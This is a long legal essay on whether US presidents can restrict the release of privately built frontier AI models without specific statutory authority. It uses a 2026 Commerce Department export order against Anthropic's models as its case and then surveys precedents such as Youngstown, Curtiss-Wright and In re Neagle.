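# Whether executives can restrict privately developed frontier technology without specific statutory authority

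## The question and the kinds of authority an executive can claim

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, a private AI company, that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No act of Congress specifically let the department restrict the release of an AI model, so it relied on a general export law from 2018. The order raised an older question of whether a president, or any government, may forbid, delay or limit the release of privately built technology when no statute specifically authorizes it.

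The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. Commerce later withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to act through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

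That leaves three separate questions. The first is whether an executive has any power of its own to restrict the technology. If it doesn't, the second is whether a broad statute written for other purposes could supply that power. The third is whether an executive with neither could get the same result by pressuring the company.

### Whom an executive order binds

In the American system, Congress makes the laws, the president and the departments under him carry them out, and the courts decide disputes, including whether the president has gone further than the law allows. Congress ordinarily makes the rules about what every company may sell. But a president can act faster, by signing an order in an afternoon when a law can take years to pass.

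An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that no statute gives presidents a general authority to issue them, although everyone accepts that they can. One of George Washington's first orders asked the heads of his departments for a clear account of their affairs, and the basic form is still a superior instructing his staff. A separate Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Executive Orders*, quotes a 1957 House committee as saying that orders govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", and that the president has no power over private citizens except what the Constitution or a statute grants him.

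To see what "indirectly" means, suppose a president signs an order forbidding companies to release a certain kind of software, and one company releases it anyway. Someone then has to enforce the order, for example a prosecutor by filing charges or an agency by imposing a fine. Those officials work under statutes, and if no statute makes the release an offence, the prosecutor has nothing to charge. Sylvain (2025) made the same point in *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court* about a December 2025 order directed against state AI laws. The president can instruct the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, he argued, but they must stay within the statutes that govern them. Sylvain, a law professor, is a fierce critic of that order, but on this point he is describing ordinary doctrine. Richards treats it as settled law that an order's authority "must stem either from an act of Congress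 or from the Constitution itself".

A person or company that stands to be injured by an order can challenge it in federal court (American Constitution Society, 2025). Plaintiffs usually sue the officials who would enforce the order, because the Supreme Court does not allow direct review of the president's own acts under the Administrative Procedure Act.

An order can survive, though, even if the president lacked the power to issue it when he signed it. In 1923 President Harding set aside a petroleum reserve in Alaska, and it was unclear whether the statute then in force let him include land under water. In *United States v. Alaska* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress had later ratified the order in the law that made Alaska a state. Richards cites this as an example of authority granted after the fact. An order can also lose its force after it is signed, since a later president can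 generally revoke it, and Congress can nullify it if it rests on power Congress delegated.

### The police power, and why governors don't simply have it

A US president must find a legal basis for restricting something dangerous because the federal government has no general power to govern for the sake of health, safety, morals and welfare. That power, known as the police power, belongs to the states. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), which the Federal Bar Association (2015) discusses, the Supreme Court described it as the states' "broad authority to enact legislation for the public good" and said that the federal government lacks the same authority. Rodriguez (2024) recounts how the police power expanded over the nineteenth century from righting specific wrongs between neighbours to promoting the public good.

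In *The Police Power and Federalism*, Rodriguez rejects the claim that there is a national police power, pointing out that even the dissenting justices in the modern cases on the limits of federal power never argued for one. Congress can still achieve many of the same ends by regulating interstate commerce. Drug laws, for example, exist at both the state and federal levels. Justia's *Federal Police Power*, an annotation of the Constitution, includes a unanimous Supreme Court opinion rejecting the objection that a commerce regulation works just like a police measure. A federal law on releasing AI models, which companies sell across state lines, would therefore have a fairly strong constitutional basis. But the commerce power belongs to Congress, and a president does not acquire it when Congress leaves it unused.

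The same division runs through the states, where the legislature holds the police power, though people often attribute it to the governor. Williams and Sevor begin their survey of governors' emergency powers with a court's statement that a governor has "only those powers delegated to him by the Constitution and the statutes". Those powers can be very large, and governors in all fifty states may issue executive orders and declare emergencies, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Legislative Oversight of Emergency Executive Powers*. The law review study *Constitutional and Statutory Bases of Governors’ Emergency Powers* traces the authority mainly to state constitutions, and sometimes also to statutes that lend the governor a share of the legislature's police power. In *Binding the Bound*, Weiss (2021) surveyed the emergency statutes of all fifty states and found that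 they give governors virtually all emergency rule-making power. In West Virginia, for example, a large-scale threat beyond local control is enough to invoke emergency powers if the safety and welfare of the inhabitants require them, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' compilation.

Michigan shows how such a delegation can fail. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on emergency statutes from 1945 and 1976. In October 2020, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Midwest Inst. of Health, PLLC v. Governor of Mich* that the 1976 act gave her no authority to declare an emergency over the pandemic after April 30 of that year. A majority also found the 1945 act unconstitutional because it unlawfully delegated legislative power to the executive, according to ICLE's *Navigate Your Practice Through COVID-19*, a guide for Michigan lawyers. A governor acting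 under a broad statute can therefore still lose because the legislature delegated too much power. The ruling binds only Michigan, but the same concern appears in federal cases.

### Four grounds for a restriction

An executive who wants to stop or limit a release can claim four kinds of authority, listed here from strongest to weakest.

The strongest kind of authority is a specific statute, which names the technology or the kind of restriction and gives the executive the power to impose the restriction. For example, federal law forbids a company to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A company that is refused approval can hardly dispute the agency's authority to decide, though it may dispute the science. A few statutes give this kind of power to the president personally. Immigration law, for instance, lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners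 whose entry he finds would harm the interests of the United States.

The next kind of authority is a general statute, which gives broad powers (over exports, emergencies or defence production) without naming the restriction in question. In April 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to try to keep meat and poultry plants open through the pandemic. The Act lets a president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. Trump made that finding for meat, and Richards expects that the government would have cited the Act's delegation of power to defend the order in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which Commerce relied in June 2026,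 is also a general statute.

When an executive relies on a general statute, the dispute is nearly always about how broadly to read its words. Sylvain recalls the Justice Department's attempt to use the federal law on controlled substances against Oregon doctors who prescribed lethal doses to terminally ill patients under a state law. The department announced that this was not a "legitimate medical purpose". The statute covered the drugs, but the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. Oregon* that it did not give the department the power it claimed over medical practice, in part because Congress had not clearly authorized it.

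Inherent power is power that the executive claims directly under the constitution, without a statute. President Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948 partly as commander in chief, more than fifteen years before the Civil Rights Act. His claim to authority was strong because he was commanding his own soldiers. Such claims weaken quickly outside the areas where the president leads, and sometimes inside them. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum issued to give effect to an International Court of Justice ruling had no legal force, even though presidents lead in foreign affairs.

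Long-standing practice can support an executive's claim of authority. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.*, the Court upheld presidential orders reserving public land, although no specific statute allowed them, because presidents had issued at least 252 such orders before 1910 and Congress had gone along with the practice. But that case concerned the government's own land, and there is no comparable record of presidential orders holding back private inventions.

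The last and weakest is residual power, the power said to remain beyond what the constitution and statutes list. It is often tied to a duty to protect the general welfare. A mayor would be relying on it if he closed a private fairground because a storm was coming and looked for an ordinance only afterwards. Whether the law allows this varies by country. The Philippine Supreme Court has accepted a form of residual power, while the US Supreme Court struck down Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills because no statute or constitutional provision authorized it. In that case, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts by whether Congress had authorized them, kept silent or opposed them, and US courts still start from his grouping.

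### What the restriction does to the developer

The amount of authority an executive needs also depends on what it wants to do. A request needs none, at least on paper, because the developer may refuse and keep all its rights. For example, on June 2, 2026, the White House set up a voluntary 30-day process for reviewing very capable models before release (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*). Later that month, Mayer Brown reports, another AI developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. A firm may still feel pressure to comply when the government also controls its export licences.

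The executive needs legal authority once it penalises refusal to comply. A limit on who may use a product leaves the rest of the market open, and an executive can often find a statute to support it if the excluded people are abroad, since export laws already cover foreign recipients. A licensing rule goes further because the developer may release nothing until an official agrees. The government then needs a law that prohibits unlicensed release and names who grants licences, and a court will usually expect some standard for deciding applications. A ban is stricter still because the developer cannot apply for permission. Seizure takes the technology from its owner, so the executive needs both authority to take private property and money to pay for it.

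The June 2026 order shows how these categories blur in practice. It required only an end to access by foreign nationals, not a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). A letter to the Commerce secretary from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), calls it a licence requirement on "public distribution" of a frontier model. Both descriptions are fair, and for a customer in Ohio the effect was a ban. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that two weeks later Commerce lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations, which made the measure much more plainly a limit on users. A court would have to decide whether to judge such an order by its wording or by its foreseeable effects.

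### Frontier models, hosted and published

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. It can write, program and answer questions across most subjects, and some frontier models have more alarming abilities. Forrest reports that, according to Anthropic, an early version of Mythos found security flaws in every operating system and every web browser. The law does not yet have a fixed threshold for what counts as a frontier model. The June 2 order refers to "covered frontier models", but the government had yet to develop the tests to identify them, and it may classify those tests.

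Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is the plan for how those numbers combine. The developer's computers calculate the weights during training. A developer can offer the working model to the public in two different ways.

When a model is hosted, its weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send questions through a website or an API (a channel through which one program calls on another) and receive only the answers. The developer can cut anyone off at any time. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run them on their own machines, alter them and pass them on. Forrest observes that action after release may fail. A government that wants to restrict published weights therefore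 has to act before publication, and it must then answer the objection that it is stopping speech.

Export law has followed this difference. It is built around the transfer of machines, software or technical knowledge to a foreign recipient. Sending model weights to a firm abroad fits that idea quite well, and a January 2025 rule extended export controls to weights, though the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. A foreigner who uses a hosted model receives no weights. The Commerce Department's export office said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the office's website when the department treated API access to Anthropic's models as something it could license.

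So the export rules had least clearly covered the kind of release that officials can most easily stop. Mayer Brown also takes a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access, as a sign that the department did not already have it. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, since legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing powers. The three advisory opinions are better evidence, because in them the department described the limits of its own rules.

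## Arguments for an executive power that no statute grants

If no statute covers a release, a president who still wants to stop it has to find the power in the Constitution itself. The argument that he can do so has three premises:

1. Article II gives the president "the executive Power" without the words "herein granted", which limit the powers of Congress in Article I. The president therefore holds all executive power, and not just the items that Article II goes on to list.
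2. Executive power includes protecting the public from serious danger.
3. Where no law covers the matter, the president may use that power without waiting for Congress.

If these arguments are all correct, a president could forbid a company to release a dangerous product whenever Congress had passed no law about it. The argument from the wording of Article II has serious defenders, but even their version gives a president very little control over private companies. The arguments that public danger or the absence of a law gives the president this power are weaker, and the court cases cited for them mostly concern other questions.

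### The words "herein granted"

In 1793 Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, argued from the Constitution's wording that the president's executive power extends beyond the powers listed there. President Washington had proclaimed the United States neutral in the war between Britain and France. The country had a defence treaty with France, and critics objected that Washington had no authority to issue the proclamation. In *Pacificus, no. 1*, Hamilton replied that Article I gives Congress only the legislative powers "herein granted", while Article II grants the executive power without that limit. Article II also lists particular powers, such as commanding the army and receiving ambassadors, but Hamilton thought the drafters had listed these out of caution, "leaving the rest to flow from the general grant". He considered Congress's power to declare war and the Senate's share in treaties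 exceptions to that grant and therefore wanted to read them narrowly.

Thomas Jefferson was alarmed enough to urge James Madison to "cut [Hamilton] to pieces in the face of the public", according to the introduction to Hamilton and Madison's *The Pacificus Helvidius Debate*. Madison replied in *"Helvidius" No. I* (1793) that an executive's job is to carry out laws, so a properly executive act requires an existing law. He argued that treaties and declarations of war are not executive by nature because they make new law. He suspected that Hamilton had taken the idea from Britain, where both powers belonged to the king. In a later essay, printed in Madison's *Helvidius Nos. 1, 2, and 4*, he denied that the president and Congress could each hold the same power independently, because one of them would be doing the other's work.

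Hamilton also argued that the president's duty to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed" was enough to justify the proclamation, without his broader theory. He called it "entirely erroneous" to think that the proclamation made new law, since it only told citizens what the law already required and warned them of the existing penalties. Even those penalties proved doubtful when a jury acquitted Gideon Henfield, an American prosecuted for serving on a French privateer, and in 1794 Congress passed a Neutrality Act to make such conduct a crime. So the founding example of residual power doesn't show a president creating a prohibition, which is what an order against releasing a lawful product would do.

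Scholars still argue about who was right. *In Search of Prerogative* (Wurman, 2020) describes the modern form of Hamilton's position, the "residual vesting thesis", which holds that the president received all the powers of the British executive except those that the Constitution gave to someone else. The Heritage Foundation's *Executive Vesting Clause* defends a broad reading by comparing the opening words of the first three articles, much as Hamilton did. It says that executive power included, at a minimum, carrying out the laws, conducting foreign affairs and controlling executive officers.

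*Article II Vests Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative* (Mortenson 2019) is the fullest attack on this argument. Mortenson surveyed eighteenth-century books and concluded that "executive power" meant only the power to execute law, "an empty vessel until there were laws or instructions that needed executing". He reports the same result in *The Executive Power Clause*, after going through the records of drafting, ratification and early legislation. Steilen, a legal historian, takes a position in between. He accepts that the clause grants real power, but only the power to carry out law. In his view, any prerogatives come from the list in Article II, and statutes and court decisions can regulate them within limits.

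Hamilton's defense of the national bank in 1791 is also some evidence against reading Article II's Vesting Clause as a grant of unlisted powers. He did not claim that the president had a residual power to charter the bank, although chartering corporations was a well-known power of the British king. Justice Jackson, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952), refused to read the clause as a "grant in bulk of all conceivable executive power". He asked why the drafters would have listed specific powers, some of them trifling, if they had already given the president all executive power.

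Mortenson seems to have the better historical argument, though his opponents are right that the difference in wording needs some explanation. But a company facing a release restriction hardly needs him to be right. The Heritage list includes no power to regulate private trade at home. Yoo, a law professor known for defending very broad presidential power, accepts that Congress holds the authority over interstate commerce and uses it to make domestic law. English judges decided in the *Case of Proclamations* (1610) that the king could not create a new offence by proclamation, so a president who inherited every remaining royal power would still be unable to do so.

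### Protecting the public

The best authority for an unwritten executive power to protect is *In re Neagle* (1890). David Terry and his wife had lost a lawsuit before Justice Stephen Field of the Supreme Court and threatened to kill him. The attorney general arranged for a deputy marshal, David Neagle, to guard Field on his travels through California. When Terry attacked Field during a rail journey in 1889, Neagle shot Terry dead, and California arrested Neagle.

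A federal statute allowed a judge to free a prisoner held by a state for an act done "in pursuance of a law of the United ...". California, which was holding a marshal for an act he did as a bodyguard, argued that there was no such law because no act of Congress told marshals to act as bodyguards. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *In re Neagle* records that the U.S. Supreme Court freed the marshal by six votes to two. The Court reasoned that the president's duty to see the laws carried out went beyond the express terms of statutes and included "all the protection implied by the nature of the government".

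Justice Miller illustrated that broad-sounding phrase with narrow examples. A president could send guards with the mail if robbers threatened it, or post them on public land to stop timber theft. The navy could rescue a man abroad who had begun the process of becoming an American citizen. At home, the government was protecting its own officers and property, mostly against people who were already breaking the law. Miller also found a statute that gave federal marshals the same powers as local sheriffs, and a California sheriff could stop a murder. The two dissenters thought that even the authority to give a judge a bodyguard had to come "primarily from Congress".

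*In re Debs* (1895) comes closer to private conduct. In 1894 the American Railway Union boycotted trains that carried Pullman sleeping cars, and rail traffic through Chicago stalled. The government obtained a court order against the obstruction, and the union's president, Eugene Debs, went to jail for defying it. vLex's *Debs, In Re 158 U.S. 564 (1895)* notes that the unanimous opinion rested on general principles of national supremacy, not on a statute authorizing the order. Justice Brewer wrote that "the strong arm of the national government" could brush away obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail.

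The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Debs* gives a president much less power than that sentence suggests. Brewer listed half a dozen statutes to show that Congress had already taken charge of interstate railways, and added that it had built the whole postal system. The government was therefore protecting something that Congress had decided to run or regulate. It also claimed that the strikers were blocking the trains by force, and it asked a court for an injunction. The union's lawyers complained that this deprived their clients of a jury, and Brewer answered that no local jury would convict if most of the state had joined the obstruction. He also praised the government for asking judges to decide who was right instead of settling the matter with "the bayonet of the soldier".

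In *Debs* the government acted to keep commerce moving, but a release restriction stops it, and a company that puts a product on sale is not blocking anyone else's trade. A president could still ask a court for an order, as the government did in *Debs*, but he would have to show the court that the company was doing something unlawful.

Monaghan (1993), in *The Protective Power of the Presidency*, named the more modest reading of these cases. The protective power lets a president defend the personnel, property and operations of the federal government without a statute. A president could use it to post guards around a federal laboratory, for example, but not to close a private laboratory on the ground that its products might one day hurt the public. The hard cases are those in which a private product threatens the government itself. In those cases, the power most naturally supports defensive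 steps, such as keeping the product out of government buildings.

According to Redish (2024), the strongest theories of presidential control rest partly on a separate assumption that a grave enough emergency extends the president's power. In *The Imbecilic Executive* ("imbecilic" in its old sense of "weak"), Prakash (2013) argues that the original Constitution contained no such emergency power. He argues that the early president could not seize property, suspend the right of prisoners to challenge their detention or impose martial law, however serious the crisis. He finds the same weakness in the late eighteenth-century English monarchy, the state governors and Washington's command of the Continental Army.

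Prakash's view carries extra weight because he has no general dislike of strong presidents. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) describes him as a long-time leading advocate of the unitary executive, the theory that the president must control the whole executive branch. That theory is consistent with his view, because complete authority over executive officials doesn't give a president authority over a private company. The best reply to Prakash is that practice has changed since the founding, and he concedes this when he writes that Lincoln's conduct in the Civil War made "respectable what once was unthinkable". The founding evidence doesn't settle the matter for someone who thinks long practice can change what the Constitution allows. But Lincoln was fighting a rebellion, so his example is much weaker support for banning a commercial product in peacetime.

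### Acting where no law covers the matter

The idea that an executive may fill gaps in the law is older than the United States. In Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 13-15*, the English philosopher John Locke calls this power prerogative and defines it as acting "according to discretion for the public good", without a law and sometimes even against one. He argues that legislatures do not always sit, are too large to act quickly, and cannot foresee everything. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house, which the law protects, to stop a fire from spreading through a street.

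Locke put limits on this power that his modern admirers sometimes leave out. Where the law gives no direction, the executive may act only until the legislature "can conveniently be assembled". The people may restrict the power by law without taking anything that was rightfully the ruler's. Locke also worried that a bad ruler would claim as his right whatever people had once allowed a good one to do. If the people and a ruler disagree about whether he has used the power properly, there is "no judge on earth" to settle it, and the people may in the end have to resist him.

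This last point fits the United States badly, since its courts can judge the president's acts. Madison wrote in a footnote that Locke's chapter on prerogative showed how far his reason was "clouded by the royalism of the Englishman". Even on Locke's own terms, prerogative suits an emergency such as a fire much better than a technology that takes years to build. If Congress is in session and knows about the problem, the president has no gap to fill.

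Theodore Roosevelt, in his *Autobiography* (1913), described the president as a "steward of the people" who could do anything the nation needed unless the Constitution or a law forbade it. During the coal strike of 1902, he planned to have the army take over and run the mines if talks failed. The talks succeeded, so no court ruled on the plan.

Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, replied in *Our Chief Magistrate and His Powers* (1916) that a president must trace every power to a specific grant, or to something fairly implied in one. He denied that there was an "undefined residuum of power" to use for the public good, and warned that such a doctrine could do irreparable injustice to private rights. Under Taft's theory, a president would need to show legal authority for restricting a company, whereas under Roosevelt's the company would have to find a law that forbids the restriction.

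Taft's theory fits better with the ordinary rule that people may do whatever the law does not forbid. If Congress has passed no law about a product, it has not necessarily decided to let the president choose. It may have never considered the matter, been unable to agree, or wanted to leave the market alone.

The case that best supports Roosevelt's theory is *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), which arose from an order by President Taft. In 1909 he closed more than three million acres of federal land in California and Wyoming to new oil claims, although an 1897 statute had opened such land to private claimants. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to three, presuming from the long practice described earlier that Congress had consented.

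Taft's withdrawal did more than fill a gap in the law, since it held back land that a statute had offered to the public. But the land was public, so the Court could compare Congress to an owner who lets his agent manage an estate in a certain way for years. The Court added that a president cannot create a power simply by using it. Taft had also been unsure of his authority, so he asked Congress for clear power to withdraw land, and it passed a statute in 1910.

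### Foreign affairs

Presidents fare much better in court when they can describe a measure as foreign policy. The law review article *Implied Presidential and Congressional Powers* notes that presidents' power over foreign affairs and national security is mainly implied. It cites a remark by Harold Koh, a former dean of Yale Law School, that the president almost always wins such cases.

The case usually cited for such a power is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), which involved a private company's products. Bolivia and Paraguay were at war over the Chaco region. In 1934 Congress passed a resolution that let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales in the United States to the two countries if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He imposed one the same day. The government then charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia, and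 the company argued that Congress had given the president too much of its lawmaking power.

The Court rejected that argument by seven votes to one. Justice Sutherland also called the president the "sole organ of the federal government in the field of international relations", with powers that did not depend on an act of Congress. Government lawyers have quoted the passage ever since. But the Court did not need the passage to decide the case, because Congress had authorized the ban, as Jackson pointed out in *Youngstown*. Sutherland took the phrase from a speech John Marshall gave in Congress in 1800, defending a president who had handed over a suspect under a treaty.

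Of the four cases, this is the closest to a release restriction, because the government stopped a private manufacturer from supplying a willing buyer. It is also the one in which the president had specific statutory authority. The resolution specified the kind of goods, the conflict and the restriction. If the president could have imposed the ban alone, Congress would have had little reason to pass the resolution, though legislators sometimes want to support a power the president already has.

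### Why the General Welfare Clause doesn't help

The Constitution's "general Welfare" clause gives the president no power to restrict a technology, though people sometimes cite it as a source of that power. The clause is in Article I, which sets out the powers of Congress, and covers collecting taxes, paying debts and providing for defence and welfare. In *United States v. Butler* (1936), the Supreme Court held that it concerns taxing and spending and is not a separate power to do whatever would be good for the country. Congress could use it to fund safety tests on a new technology or to tax the technology, but would need another power to ban it.

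The phrase "general welfare" also appears in the Constitution's preamble, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) that the preamble grants no powers. Justice Brewer wrote in *In re Debs* (1895) of a government's duties for "the general welfare", but he was explaining why the United States could bring a lawsuit even without money at stake. The Philippine Supreme Court has tied a residual presidential power to the general welfare, but it was interpreting the Philippine constitution.

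### Acting first and asking Congress afterwards

Another way to defend a president who acts without authority is to admit that he broke the law but argue that he was right to do it. Bradley (2013), in *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality*, calls this the extralegal approach. He contrasts it with the strict view that ordinary law binds the president even in an emergency, and with the view that courts should read the law more generously during an emergency.

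In 1807 a British warship fired on an American frigate, the *Chesapeake*, while Congress was away. President Jefferson bought supplies for gunpowder and gunboats without waiting for Congress to vote the money, and asked it to approve the purchases when it returned. He defended the purchases in an 1810 letter to John Colvin, arguing that saving the country was a higher duty than obeying the written law, but that an officer who broke the law for that reason had to accept the risk and trust the country to judge him fairly.

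Lincoln went much further in 1861. After the Civil War began, he enlarged the army and navy, spent public money without authority and suspended habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court review his detention. He told Congress in July that he had taken some of these steps "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would ratify them. In August Congress approved his military orders as if it had authorized them in advance, but it did not pass a law on suspending habeas corpus until 1863. Lincoln is not a pure example, though, because he also argued that the Constitution let him suspend habeas corpus himself.

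Oren Gross built a theory from these episodes in *Chaos and Rules* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2003). He argued that officials may break the law to respond to a disaster, provided they say openly what they have done. The public or its representatives then decide whether to approve the act or punish it. The advantage of this approach is that it leaves the law unchanged. If a court strains a statute to approve one emergency order, the next president inherits the strained reading. Locke saw much the same danger in the reigns of good princes.

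The weak point in Gross's proposal is that it relies on presidents to admit they broke the law. They almost never do, because their lawyers can usually write an opinion saying that the law allows what they want to do. The risk of punishment will deter needless lawbreaking, as Gross hopes, only if punishment is a real possibility. A president who expects forgiveness has less reason to hold back, and the people who judge him may still be frightened.

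Under this approach, the order is unlawful from the day the company receives it. The company can go to court, and a judge can block the order without waiting for Congress to act. Congress might later ratify the order, as it did with Harding's Alaskan reserve, but only if it could have authorized it in the first place. Congress also couldn't make the company's earlier refusal to comply a crime, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

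An official who carried out such an order once risked personal liability too. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Captain George Little seized a Danish ship on its way from a French port. His instructions from the president's navy secretary allowed it, but the statute covered only ships sailing to French ports. The Supreme Court held in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) that he owed the owners damages, and Congress passed a law in 1807 to cover his loss. Officials today have much broader immunity from such claims, so they have less to fear from carrying out an order that Congress never ratifies.

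## How US courts test presidential action: the steel seizure case

In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. The ruling is the leading American precedent on what a president may do to private business without a statute. The six justices in the majority disagreed about why he lost, and the test courts now use for presidential action comes from one of their separate opinions.

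### The strike and the seizure

In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on a new contract. On December 18 the union announced it would strike when the existing contract expired at the end of the month. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union put off its strike. In March 1952 the union accepted the board's recommendations, but the companies rejected them. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

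A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed an executive order telling Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the mills. Sawyer directed the company presidents to keep running them, now as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again on April 21 to say that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

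The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a government lawyer told the trial judge that the seizure rested on the president's inherent executive powers, not on any statute. The judge rejected that claim and ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the companies.

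Truman lost the case even though the emergency was hardly in dispute. The secretary of defense swore that 84 percent of the national output of certain alloy steels went into military goods, and that American troops in Korea were holding the line "with ammunition and not with the lives of our troops". The companies offered nothing to contradict him. A company fighting a release restriction could likewise concede that its product is dangerous and still argue that the president has no power to stop its release.

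### What Congress had and had not allowed

The opinions in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) discuss at length statutes that Truman did not use. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that failed to fill a government order for defence goods. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let him requisition equipment and acquire land through the courts. The government admitted that it had not met either law's conditions, and called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

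The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 dealt directly with strikes that endangered national health or safety. It let the president appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days. If the dispute was still unsettled, he had to report to Congress. While debating the act, the House voted more than three to one against an amendment that would have let the president seize a struck industry. Senator Robert Taft, one of the act's sponsors, explained that Congress could always pass an emergency law for a particular strike.

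The government had no statute to rely on, so it argued that three clauses of the Constitution together let the president prevent a national catastrophe. These clauses give him the executive power, make him commander in chief, and require him to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

### Black and Douglas: the president may not make law

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Command of the armed forces did not include the power to take private property to stop labour disputes from halting production. The duty to execute the laws counted against Truman, because it "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker".

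Black supported this by noting that the order, like a statute, gave reasons for a policy, made that policy a rule, and authorized an official to make further rules to carry it out. Congress could have done all of that, so Truman was carrying out his own policy instead of one Congress had chosen. Black gave no weight to earlier seizures by other presidents, because their conduct could not take away Congress's lawmaking power.

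A presidential ban on selling a product would plainly fail Black's test because it would create a rule for private conduct. But the test is not always simple to apply, because presidents and agencies often issue rules under broad statutes, and a court must then decide how much power Congress delegated.

Justice William O. Douglas joined Black and added that only Congress could authorize a seizure, or make one lawful afterwards. He reasoned that the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and only Congress can raise the money. This argument would help a company less if the government delayed a sale instead of taking its property, because the government does not always owe compensation for restricting how people use their property.

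### Frankfurter: practice that Congress has accepted

Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the separation of powers was more flexible than Black had made it sound. In his view, long practice could help settle what "executive Power" means, serving as a "gloss", or explanation, that experience adds to the Constitution's text. The practice had to be "systematic, unbroken", known to Congress over a long period, and never before questioned.

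Frankfurter then looked for a practice of seizing industry as well established as the land withdrawals in *Midwest Oil*. Woodrow Wilson had seized industrial property during the First World War, but he acted, or claimed to act, under statutes. Franklin Roosevelt had made twelve seizures before Congress gave him a general wartime power to do so in 1943. Existing laws covered three of those, and six more came after Congress had declared war. That left three, all from June to December 1941, which Frankfurter thought were far too few to establish a practice.

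Frankfurter also thought that by declining in 1947 to give the president seizure power in advance, Congress had clearly told him to ask for it when he needed it. Frankfurter did not decide what Truman could have done if no legislation had dealt with the subject, or if the seizure had been short and had ended automatically unless Congress approved it. A president defending a brief pause on a release would probably try to rely on those undecided questions.

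### Jackson's three categories

As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, Justice Robert Jackson had publicly defended one of the 1941 seizures, at an aircraft plant in California. The government quoted him to support Truman. Jackson replied that a judge could not accept an advocate's "self-serving press statements" as authority, even if he had been the advocate himself.

His opinion starts from the idea that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done. He described three situations:

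1. **Authorization.** The president acts with the express or implied approval of Congress. He has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden. If he loses, it is usually because the whole federal government lacks the power.
2. **Silence.** Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. Inaction by Congress may then invite him to act.
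3. **Opposition.** The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb", because he has only his own powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. He can win only if Congress has no authority to stop him.

Jackson placed the seizure in the category of presidential action that Congress opposes. The government had admitted that no statute authorized it, and Congress had not been silent, because it had passed laws on when and how the government could seize property. Truman had followed none of them. He could therefore win only if Congress had no power to control the seizure of industries on strike, and Jackson thought Congress clearly had that power.

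Jackson also refused to recognize an unwritten emergency power. The drafters of the Constitution knew about emergencies, he wrote, and probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's constitution after the First World War let its president suspend individual rights in a crisis, and governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Congress could grant emergency powers in advance and limit them. In 1939 the attorney general listed 99 such grants.

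### The votes that made the majority, and the dissent

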